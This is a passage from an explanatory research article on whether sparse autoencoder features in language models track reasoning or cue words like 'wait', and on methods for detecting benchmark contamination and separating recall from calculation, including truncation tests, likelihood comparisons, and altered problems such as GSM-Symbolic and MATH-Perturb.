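Galichin and colleagues have some evidence against a purely verbal explanation. None of their 46 features appeared in an autoencoder trained on the base model, and only 4% appeared after they trained that autoencoder further on reasoning traces. When they used both the traces and the reasoning model, 60% appeared. If the features only detected words, more of them should have appeared in the base model, because it was given the same words. But a model that has learned to write "wait" may also represent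 the word differently, so these results don't show that the features track reasoning.

Ma and colleagues used the same autoencoder for their tests on the R1-distilled Llama model, but they selected candidate features by Cohen's d. They therefore did not test the 46 features as a group, although their results cast doubt on them. None of the criticised teams appears to have published a reply. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still cites ReasonScore as "direct evidence" that sparse features can reveal internal reasoning mechanisms.

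The criteria also exclude features that may matter for reasoning. A feature that detects "wait" fails the second criterion, but the model may use it to start a check. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) found attention heads that follow the trace step by step while the model writes its final answer. Their attention often stops near "wait" or "alternatively", where one attempt at the problem ends and a check or another attempt begins. In separate experiments, patching the activations of important tokens in a trace could change the answer. Words like "wait" may therefore help the model keep track of its solution, although the attention patterns come from a few selected heads and examples.

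The tests also covered only one feature at a time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many features. Their result supports the narrower claim that greater activity on reasoning traces is not enough to identify a reasoning feature.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reach a similar view after surveying 138 studies. They count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected texts that activate the feature. By that standard, support is weak for any label a reader might take from the example texts in Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, which presents features of R1 for behaviours such as backtracking. Stronger support requires deliberately difficult counterexamples and a description that distinguishes the feature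 from similar ones. To show that the model uses the feature, researchers also need interventions that control for the autoencoder's errors. The autoencoder never reproduces activations exactly, so replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes more than the one feature.

### A better set of texts to compare

The usual comparison changes the reasoning and the vocabulary together. To separate them, a dataset must include ordinary text with the cue words and reasoning traces without them. The invented examples below use the base-16 problem, where a model first counts 20 binary digits and then corrects the count to 19.

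| | With cue words | Without cue words |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Wait, the first digit needs only three bits, so it's 19. | The first digit needs three bits, not the four I counted. That makes 19. |
| No backtracking | Wait at the first gate, so the guard can check ticket 19. | The first gate is open. Ticket 19 is valid. |

Suppose a feature's average activations are 8 and 1 in the top row and 7 and 0 in the bottom row. The usual comparison, between the top left and bottom right, gives a difference of 8, so the feature looks like an excellent detector of backtracking. Comparing all four groups gives an effect of (8 + 1)/2 − (7 + 0)/2 = 1 for backtracking and (8 + 7)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 7 for the cue words.

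Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, rewrote passages of reasoning to remove the cue words, and wrote other passages that contain the cue words but no reasoning. Two ordinary autoencoders, which encode one token at a time, detected backtracking in passages without cue words less than 5% of the time. An autoencoder trained on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens detected it 66% of the time.

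So the failure of single-token features doesn't mean that the model's activations lack the information. A change of plan unfolds over several sentences, so a feature for a whole passage may detect it better. A third of the cases still go undetected, and the result comes from a base model reading text rather than a reasoning model solving problems.

Ma and colleagues cut all texts to 64 tokens, which may also have affected their results. A passage that short can contain "wait" without the mistake that the model is about to correct. The traces differ from the ordinary texts in subject too, especially the s1K-1.1 traces, which are mostly mathematics. A better comparison for those traces would be mathematical text of the same length that states definitions or results without deriving anything. The Pile includes scientific papers, so some of the ordinary text probably contains reasoning as well.

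The choice of traces affects which features are selected as much as the choice of ordinary text does. For the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 candidate features from s1K-1.1 and the top 100 from General Inquiry had only 11 to 32 in common, depending on the model and layer. Some of the shared features that Ma and colleagues examined detect mathematical notation or formal phrasing. A researcher should therefore select features on one collection of traces and test them on another, preferably with different cue words. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) looks for types of reasoning within traces, without predefined labels or a comparison with ordinary text. This avoids the difference in subject matter between traces and ordinary text, but the types may still reflect shared wording.

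Since a paraphrased trace is not the model's own writing, some of the traces without cue words should come from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a trace in which the model starts a check with "let us double-check" instead of "wait". Researchers could collect such cases, or ask the model to avoid certain words and keep the traces in which it still corrects a mistake. They could then test whether a feature is active before the correction, when the model has not yet written any word that signals it.

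## How can one tell whether a model saw the problems in training?

An activation that seems to hold a result the model has just worked out may instead hold one it memorised in training. Most models' training data isn't public, so researchers usually can't search it for the problems and have to look for indirect signs that the model saw them.

### Four kinds of exposure

A model may have seen a problem's text, its answer, a worked solution, or a close paraphrase or translation, and these can affect an experiment differently. The examples in the table use the GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies, which has intermediate results of 8 and 96 and an answer of 6.

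| What the model saw | What could happen in an experiment |
|---|---|
| The problem's text | The model still has to find the answer, but its activations may differ from those on a new problem simply because the words are familiar. |
| The answer | The logit lens finds 6 in an early layer, with no sign of 96 before it. This looks like fast latent reasoning, but the model recalled the 6. |
| A worked solution | A probe finds 8, 96 and 6 in the right order, although the model is reciting them. |
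| A paraphrase or translation | Any of these effects can occur, and a search of the training data for the exact text finds nothing. |

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds less obvious sources, including fragments of solutions, online discussions and training examples distilled from another model.

Worked solutions in the training data cause the most trouble because reciting one can look just like calculating. A model's written reasoning sometimes hints at recitation. On a GSM8K problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is 0, and two steps later used the correct value of 140 without noting the error. Arcuschin and colleagues found silent corrections like this in 0.4 to 2.1% of correct answers to MATH problems, and suspect that the models had memorized the problems. A model could also have worked out the answer and made a mistake only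 in writing the equation.

### Completing a truncated problem

A simple way to test whether a model has seen a problem's text is to cut the problem off partway and check whether the model completes it word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in MATH-500, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Nothing in the opening words suggests 2²⁴. Given the same words, Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question.

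The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text. It uses the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a collection of newer problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
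| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that the Qwen models saw many MATH-500 problems. The missing part has to be long for the test to be reliable, though. Even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 exactly when given the first 80% of the text, probably because many problems end in stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction."

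Wu and colleagues write in their appendix that the Qwen3 results mirror those of Qwen2.5, but this is true only of the base models. The post-trained versions score only slightly above Llama. Post-training can't undo the base model's exposure to the problems, so it has probably made the model less likely to continue a problem's text. A low completion rate is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't see the problems in training, and researchers who study a post-trained model should test its base model too.

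Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly when given 60% of each problem's text, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because that version of Llama answered only 1.6% correctly even with the full problems. The instruction-tuned Llama answered 43.6% correctly with the full text and 15.0% with 60% of it, so it must be possible to guess some answers from an incomplete problem.

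Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 53.6% accuracy on the truncated problems is still hard to explain without stored answers or solutions. The model solves 72.2% of the full problems. If it had memorised only the problem text, and solved the 54.6% of problems it could complete at that same rate, it would get about 39% right. However, the problems it can complete may be easier than average, and a completion with slightly different wording can also lead to the right answer. Accuracy also depends on the prompt format, falling to 20.2% when Wu and colleagues wrapped the same truncated problems in the model's official chat template.

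With proprietary models, researchers can at least ask for a problem by name. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Pro for problem A1 of the 1997 Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American university students, giving it only the opening words about a rectangle. Gemini gave the correct side lengths, 11 and 5, but got the rest wrong. Its version asked for the largest possible area of a triangle, while the real problem asks for the length of a side.

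They also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet part of a 1963 Putnam problem about a differential equation and told it that something was missing. Claude supplied the missing initial conditions. This is weaker evidence of memory, because a mathematician could infer those conditions from the rest of the problem.

### Comparing likelihoods

A model usually assigns a higher probability to a text it saw in training than to other ways of expressing the same thing. Researchers can therefore reword each problem and check which version the model gives the highest probability. With four rewordings per problem, the original should rank first about 20% of the time if the model never saw the problems and all five versions are equally natural. A rate of 60% over a whole dataset would suggest that the model saw the originals.

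The original problem and its rewordings are rarely equally natural. If the rewordings are clumsy, the original will rank first even if the model never saw it. If they are smoother than the original, they can hide the fact that the model saw it. Running the same comparison on problems published after the model's training shows how large this effect is.

Comparing accuracy is less informative than comparing likelihood, since a model may fail a reworded problem because it relies on memory or merely because it is sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes the effect of rewording as bidirectional, which memorisation can't fully explain.

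CoDeC, a test that Michał Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the context instead of the wording. For a problem x,

Δ(x) = average log-likelihood of x after another problem from the same dataset − average log-likelihood of x alone

An example from the same dataset normally makes a new problem easier for the model to predict, because it shows the style. If the model has memorized the problem, the example can only make it harder to predict. If adding the example raises the typical probability of a token from 0.50 to 0.55, the change, Δ, is log(0.55/0.50), or about +0.10. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85, Δ is about −0.06. The contamination score is the percentage of problems with a negative Δ.

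Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, published these scores in October 2026:

| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9 | 1.3 |

Pythia is the reference model because its training data predates MATH and GSM8K. The other four models score well above it on these datasets, but none scores above 1.3% on iGSM, a dataset of program-generated problems. The four models were therefore probably exposed to MATH and GSM8K in training. But the score isn't the percentage of problems that a model has memorised, since even Pythia scores 14.9% on MATH. Pythia may also have seen some of the problems, because many of the competition problems in MATH were online before the dataset existed.

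Llama-3.2-3B scores higher than Qwen3-4B on this test for MATH, but in the completion test, the larger Llama 3.1 8B could complete very few MATH-500 problems. The results may differ because these are different Llama models, or because a text can be familiar to a model that can't reproduce it.

As a control, Senatorov and colleagues made GSM8K+, which keeps each GSM8K story but redefines the four arithmetic operators, so that a + b might mean a + b − 2. They stated the new definitions in the prompt and recalculated the solutions. Every model's contamination score fell to 0.0%. They argue that only memorisation of the original text can explain the drop.

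This doesn't follow, because GSM8K+ keeps the original stories. If familiar stories caused the negative values of Δ, they should still have some effect. The average Δ on GSM8K+ was between +1.1 and +1.4, so one example made a typical token three to four times as likely. This is probably because every problem now contains similar definitions, which are easy to predict after one example. Their effect could hide any sign of memory in the rest of the text. A better control would measure Δ only on the words that GSM8K and GSM8K+ share.

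Likelihood tests may also miss problems that a reasoning model practised on during reinforcement learning. Ordinary training makes the model assign a higher probability to the texts it sees, whereas reinforcement learning has it write its own solutions and rewards the good ones, which may not make the problem's text more likely (*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, 2025). That study instead asks the model to critique its solution and write a second one, then compares the two, which differ more when the problem is new. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests ten detection methods on models exposed to half of each benchmark, and concludes that reinforcement learning conceals earlier contamination.

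*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of exposure in a model's activations. It reports that contamination changes the geometry of activations across layers, for example by making them more sensitive to small disturbances, and that its method detects exposure better than tests based on the model's output. If exposure by itself changes activations, a comparison of old easy problems with new hard ones may show the effect of exposure rather than of difficulty.

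### Searching the training data

If the training data is public, researchers can search it for the problems, as the SOCRATES team did for pairs of facts. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, an open model, and all the data for its later training, about 260 gigabytes in total.

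The reinforcement learning data for the language model Olmo contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the problem.

Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for semantic duplicates, which they define as training examples that are worded differently from a test problem but teach a model enough to solve it. For each test problem, they found the most similar training texts by comparing numerical summaries of their content, then had a language model judge which were duplicates. They report duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for all the problems in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

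Developers usually filter out test problems by searching for shared strings of words or characters. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several filters, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

The 76% and 100% figures depend on how reliable the judge is. It wrongly reported a duplicate in up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had marked as different. With 100 candidates per problem, and if the errors were independent, that rate would produce at least one false match for about 99.7% of problems (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰). Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model check the reported matches, which must have removed many of the errors, but even a remaining rate of 0.5% would produce at least one false match for 39% of problems. The figures could also be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the search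 covered little of the pretraining text. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the exact copies of ZebraLogic.

*Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, cites experiments in which noisy or partly masked copies of test problems raised scores almost as much as clean copies did. Searching the training data shows what it contained, but not whether the model learned anything from a particular document. Such a search is impossible for models such as Qwen, whose training data isn't public.

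### Scores before and after a release date

A model can't have memorised a problem that was first published after its training data was collected. If it scores much lower on newer problems than on older ones, it may have seen the older ones in training. This comparison requires the two sets to be equally hard, which is difficult to ensure with small exams.

Wu and colleagues report in an appendix that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each AIME problem once, it got 4 of the 30 problems from 2024 right and 5 of the 30 from 2025, which gives no sign of contamination. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, its accuracy was 18.3% for 2024 and 6.9% for 2025, which could be a sign that it saw the 2024 problems in training. But the instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy also fell, from 5.4% to 0.4%, so the 2025 exam may have been harder for models of this kind.

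Combining exam dates with truncation gives a much clearer result. Given only the first 40% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly in 14.2% of attempts on the 2024 AIME and in none on the 2025 AIME. Guessing almost never works on AIME, so most of the model's success on the 2024 exam probably depends on memory.

Release dates can also help test a particular finding. Arcuschin and colleagues found traces in which a model checks a single case of a Putnam problem, claims a general result without proof and still gives the right answer. Memorisation would explain this well, so the researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten problems from the December 2024 Putnam, held just after the model's training data ends. An automatic check flagged 17 such shortcuts and a person confirmed 14, so the behaviour can occur without memorised problems. Arcuschin and colleagues still list contamination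 as a limitation, because stated cutoff dates reduce the risk but don't remove it. A new exam can also contain a variation on an old problem.

### Did wrong rewards teach Qwen to reason?

Contamination has changed how researchers interpret a 2025 result from Rulin Shao and colleagues, who reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics scores even with random or incorrect rewards. The result was surprising because it suggested that a model might learn to reason better without any information about which answers are right.

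Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, as did rewards for matching an incorrect answer that the model often gave. Neither raised Llama's score much. A large part of Qwen's gain came from the format. Before any training, the model got 50.6% with the chat template and 72.2% without it, so a model that only learned to handle the template would appear to improve by more than 20 points.

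For a test without contamination, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, such as

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

They called the dataset RandomCalculation. Exact answers are rare because the results have many decimals, so the reward gives partial credit. For an answer a and a correct value b,

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

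where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct value is 10 and the model answers 10.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.725.

With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily on 5-step and 10-step problems, and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, its performance was unstable and didn't reliably improve. With inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, its performance collapsed. Wu and colleagues conclude that wrong rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers on MATH-500 rather than teaching it to reason.

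They also suggest how random rewards could favour memorised answers. The training algorithm limits how far each update can move a token's probability, here to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so random rewards tend to push it upward. A token at 0.5 soon reaches its limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and gains little. Memorised answers tend to start with high probabilities, so they benefit most. Other researchers dispute that this limit explains the gains.

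Besides exposure, however, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in its long decimal answers, graded rewards and lack of word problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards can also help on new problems. They trained several checkpoints of OLMo-2, an earlier open model, and tested them on newly generated school arithmetic. One checkpoint initially scored 13.5% and gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, with the best run reaching 57%.

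In another experiment, they replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. The model can't have recalled answers to meaningless questions, so random rewards must sometimes bring out a more general ability. Runs varied greatly, which may be why Wu and colleagues saw no reliable improvement. Large gains appeared only after OLMo-2's developers had begun training it on more task-focused data, so the gains may depend on earlier practice with similar problems.

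Apart from the part due to format, much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 therefore probably comes from memorization, but memorization doesn't explain every gain from random rewards. In either case, the rewards bring out something the model already had.

### What recall might look like in the activations

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, searched for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with such rewards. They applied the logit lens to two attempts at a MATH-500 problem whose answer is 4. In the successful attempt, a first signal appeared in layer 19, and the perceptron in layer 23 then strongly favoured "4". In the other attempt, the signal in layer 19 was weaker and the model answered 3, although the perceptrons in layers 23 to 25 still favoured "4". Yan and colleagues interpret this as a stored answer that the model doesn't always retrieve,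 but the same pattern could appear if the model calculated 4 and still answered 3.

Their interventions are better evidence. After the training, the model correctly answered 98% of the MATH-500 questions that they considered leaked. When they reset the perceptrons in layers 18 to 20 to their earlier weights, accuracy on these questions fell to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

Their method for deciding which questions had leaked is the weak point. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. When the same pattern appeared on LiveMathBench, they attributed it to better formatting. They also treat the MinervaMath dataset as contaminated, but in Wu and colleagues' test Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 problems from 60% of the text. In the test where they reset the layers, the original model got 78%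 of the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions right, although the selection rule should have excluded every question that model could answer. The labels must therefore depend a lot on sampling or prompt format.

Yan and colleagues also trained a probe on layer 19 to recognise leaked questions. It flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, and none of the 130 from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. Suppressing 50 neurons whenever the probe flagged a question removed 19 of the 128 correct answers. The model may have retrieved the other 109 from memory stored elsewhere, or calculated them.

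### Seen, but still calculated

A model that has seen a problem may still work out the answer. In the 2²⁴ example, Qwen2.5-7B recalled the question and then wrote out a solution. The answer, 7, is the number of divisors of 24 greater than 1, which is easy to count. The model may have remembered the answer or counted the divisors, and the completion test doesn't show which.

Senatorov and colleagues' experiment with redefined operators has the same ambiguity. They trained Qwen3-4B to write its solution as a graph of operations, followed by an answer. Executing these graphs gave the right result for 44.3% of GSM8K+ problems, but the model's stated answer was right for only 0.2% and matched the original GSM8K answer for 42.0%. The team concludes that the model was giving memorised answers, but it may instead have produced them by ignoring the new definitions and using ordinary arithmetic.

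Seeing problems in training can also make a model better at similar problems without revealing their answers. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, though the model hadn't seen the answers to the second. It didn't rise on a related test, but that test may be too hard to show an improvement, since Olmo scores close to chance on it. A circuit found in such a model might perform real reasoning steps that work only on problems in the style of MuSR.

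An overall contamination rate can't show which answers a model recalled. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators* (Okita, 2026) starts with the 393 MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved without help. It applies Wu and colleagues' 54.6% rate to this number and estimates that at most 214 of the answers were contaminated and at least 179 were not. But 214 isn't an upper limit, because the 54.6% comes from the base model and counts only exact completions. The calculation also doesn't identify the clean problems, which are the ones a researcher would want to use.

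Researchers can learn more by running the completion test on each problem and reporting the experiment's results separately for problems the model can and can't complete. If a probe finds intermediate results only on problems the model can complete, recall is a likely explanation. Recall can't be the main explanation if the probe finds them just as often on new problems of similar difficulty. Researchers can also change the numbers in a problem, as in the tests on MGSM, so that a memorised answer is no longer correct.

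## How do altered problems separate recall from calculation?

As in the tests on MGSM, changing a problem's meaning should usually change its answer, while rewording it should not. A model that calculates will follow this pattern, apart from occasional errors. A model that recalls a stored answer will keep giving it after the numbers change, and may fail to retrieve it when the wording changes.

### Turning a problem into a template

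In the GSM8K cookie problem, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. A template replaces the name and the numbers with variables. Someone bakes b batches of d dozen cookies, p people share them, and each person gets

12bd / p

A program can then fill in new values, within limits. The answer should be a whole number, so p has to divide 12bd. The answer also shouldn't be 6, as in the original problem, because recall and calculation would then give the same result. For experiments on activations, 6 shouldn't be an intermediate result either. With 3 batches of 2 dozen and 8 people, for example, the answer is 9, but the first step is 3 × 2 = 6, so a 6 in the activations could be the old answer or part of the new calculation.

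Changing only the number of people, from 16 to 32, avoids this. The intermediate results are still 8 and 96, but the answer becomes 3. If the tokenizer splits 16 and 32 the same way, the two prompts also form a matched pair.

| Altered problem | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Omar bakes the cookies, 16 people | 6 | Recall or calculation |
| Omar bakes the cookies, 16 people | Anything else | Sensitivity to wording, or a slip |
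| Beth bakes the cookies, 32 people | 3 | Calculation, perhaps by a memorised method |
| Beth bakes the cookies, 32 people | 6 | Recall of the old answer, or a misread number |
| Beth bakes the cookies, 32 people | Anything else | A mistake in reading or arithmetic |

A single answer is weak evidence, so researchers need many versions of each problem. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 versions wrong. If 10 of those wrong answers are 6, the answer to the original problem, recall is a good explanation, because many other wrong answers were possible. If the 20 wrong answers are all different, the model probably just has trouble with the arithmetic.

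Accuracy alone can't distinguish recall from calculation, because altered problems may have larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, or extra sentences, which make the text longer. One control for the arithmetic is to give the model the bare calculation, such as 4 × 2 × 12 / 32. A control for length is to add a harmless sentence of the same length to the original problem.

A model that answers a new version correctly may still be using a method memorized from a worked solution, such as multiplying the first two numbers, multiplying by 12 and dividing by the third. Testing for this requires a change that makes the memorized method fail. Suppose 8 adults and 16 children share the 96 cookies, and each adult gets twice as many as each child. A child gets 96 / (2 × 8 + 16) = 3. A model that answers 4 has divided the cookies equally among the 24 people, as the memorized method would.

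### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known templates come from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which converted 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 new sets of 100 problems. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the model's range on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that the models had seen some of the original problems, and hypothesised that they reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

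Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation between sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. But scores on sets of 100 problems also vary by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points. The expected difference is smaller if the model always solves some templates and always fails others, but gaps of 12 to 15 points could easily be due to chance. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses GSM-Symbolic as a case study of why such checks are needed.

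The lower average scores deserve more attention. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open-weight models again and fitted this model to each one's answers:

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁ · variant + u

Here "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. The term u is a separate adjustment for each template, since 50 versions of one problem aren't 50 independent tests. The coefficient β₁ differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models, even before correcting for running 20 significance tests.

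They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep them similar. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The cookie problem has γ = log₁₀(4) + log₁₀(2) + log₁₀(16) ≈ 2.1, and the version with 32 people has γ ≈ 2.4. When Długosz and colleagues took γ into account, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was also not significant with any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a Python function instead of a written solution.

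With only 100 original problems, this test can easily miss a real drop of a few points, so a non-significant result doesn't rule one out. The agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence for a general drop than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to have easier numbers, every model's score on them will be a little high, even if no model memorised them.

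### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on GSM-NoOp, a dataset that adds an irrelevant detail to each problem. Accuracy fell for every model, by as much as 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

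The models did the arithmetic correctly but included a number that did not belong. No stored answer would lead a model to subtract five, so recall does not explain the error.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) attributes most of the effect to ambiguous details. The original dataset is not public, so the study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new details for 945 problems and GPT-5.5 to judge whether each was irrelevant. Only 117 passed, including a discount for buying at least 50 items in a problem where the customer buys fewer. One rejected detail was that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change the total.

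With all 945 details, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. With the 117, it fell by 0 to 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. Better models can't fully explain the smaller drops, because the GPT-4o version was the one current in 2024, when its score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

The filter may also have removed the details most likely to mislead a model, along with the ambiguous ones. The two models that judged the details agreed poorly, with one keeping 36% and the other 12%, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection. The kiwi example seems fairly clear to most readers, so ambiguity may not explain every error in the original study.

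### Changing the method

GSM-Symbolic changes names and numbers and adds clauses, but a memorised method could still solve many of its problems. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes problems changed so that the original method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The simple version has a new answer but needs the same method, and the hard version needs a different one. Both keep as much of the original text as possible.

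For example, in one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit between the first and the third. This leaves 20 of 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts. In 30% of the failures, it treated the problem as the original one and answered 1/12.

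| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All of these models are now old, and their large drops on the hard versions are difficult to interpret because those versions are harder by design, and people would do worse on them too. The wrong answers are more informative. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and estimated that memorised methods or answers caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These figures are rough because the samples are so small.

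The simple versions give the clearest evidence of memorisation, because 164 of the problems come from MATH's public training set and 115 from its test set. When the problems were changed slightly, MetaMath-13B's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Harder arithmetic would have lowered both scores, so most of the model's success on the training problems must have depended on having seen them. The pattern is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rose slightly on the test problems.

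### Changing the rules

Changing the rules of arithmetic can also make stored answers wrong. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes calculations from GSM8K solutions and applies one of nine new rules. Under one rule, "+" means multiplication, so 123 + 10 is 1,230. Other rules reverse the digits of every number, add a constant to each result or write the result in another base. A program generates new questions from a random seed, so no model can memorise the test in advance.

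A model either gets the rule or has to infer it from examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in two conditions:

| Model | Rule stated, no examples | Rule not stated, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 47.3 |

Most models scored about 20% when given neither a rule nor examples, because ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. The baseline for judging any score is therefore about 20%, not zero.

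Qwen2.5 72B got 96.4% of answers right after eight examples that used letters for the four operations, as in "5 A 4". When the examples instead gave the familiar symbols new meanings, it got 28.8% right after eight examples and only 44.5% after 512. The model's difficulty lies mostly in overriding what "+" normally means.

This kind of memory differs from a stored answer, since a model that answers 133 to 123 + 10 may still have calculated it, as with GSM8K+. Some errors involve neither kind of memory. Qwen2.5 72B got only 43.6% right even with 512 examples and an instruction to write results in a certain base, so it must have had trouble with the conversion itself.

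### What do the activations add?

When a model answers 3 to the cookie problem with 32 people without writing out its reasoning, its activations can help show how it reached that answer. For example, if the activations in a middle layer represent 6, the answer to the original problem, that would suggest the model recalled the original answer and then overrode it.

Activation patching gives a more direct test. The experimenter runs the original problem, with 16 people, but replaces the activation at "16" with the activation at "32" from the altered problem. If the model calculates, its answer should move from 6 towards 3. If it recognises the story and recalls the answer, the patch should have little effect. A patch at one layer could fail if later positions already hold a copy of the original number, so the experimenter would need to try several layers and positions.

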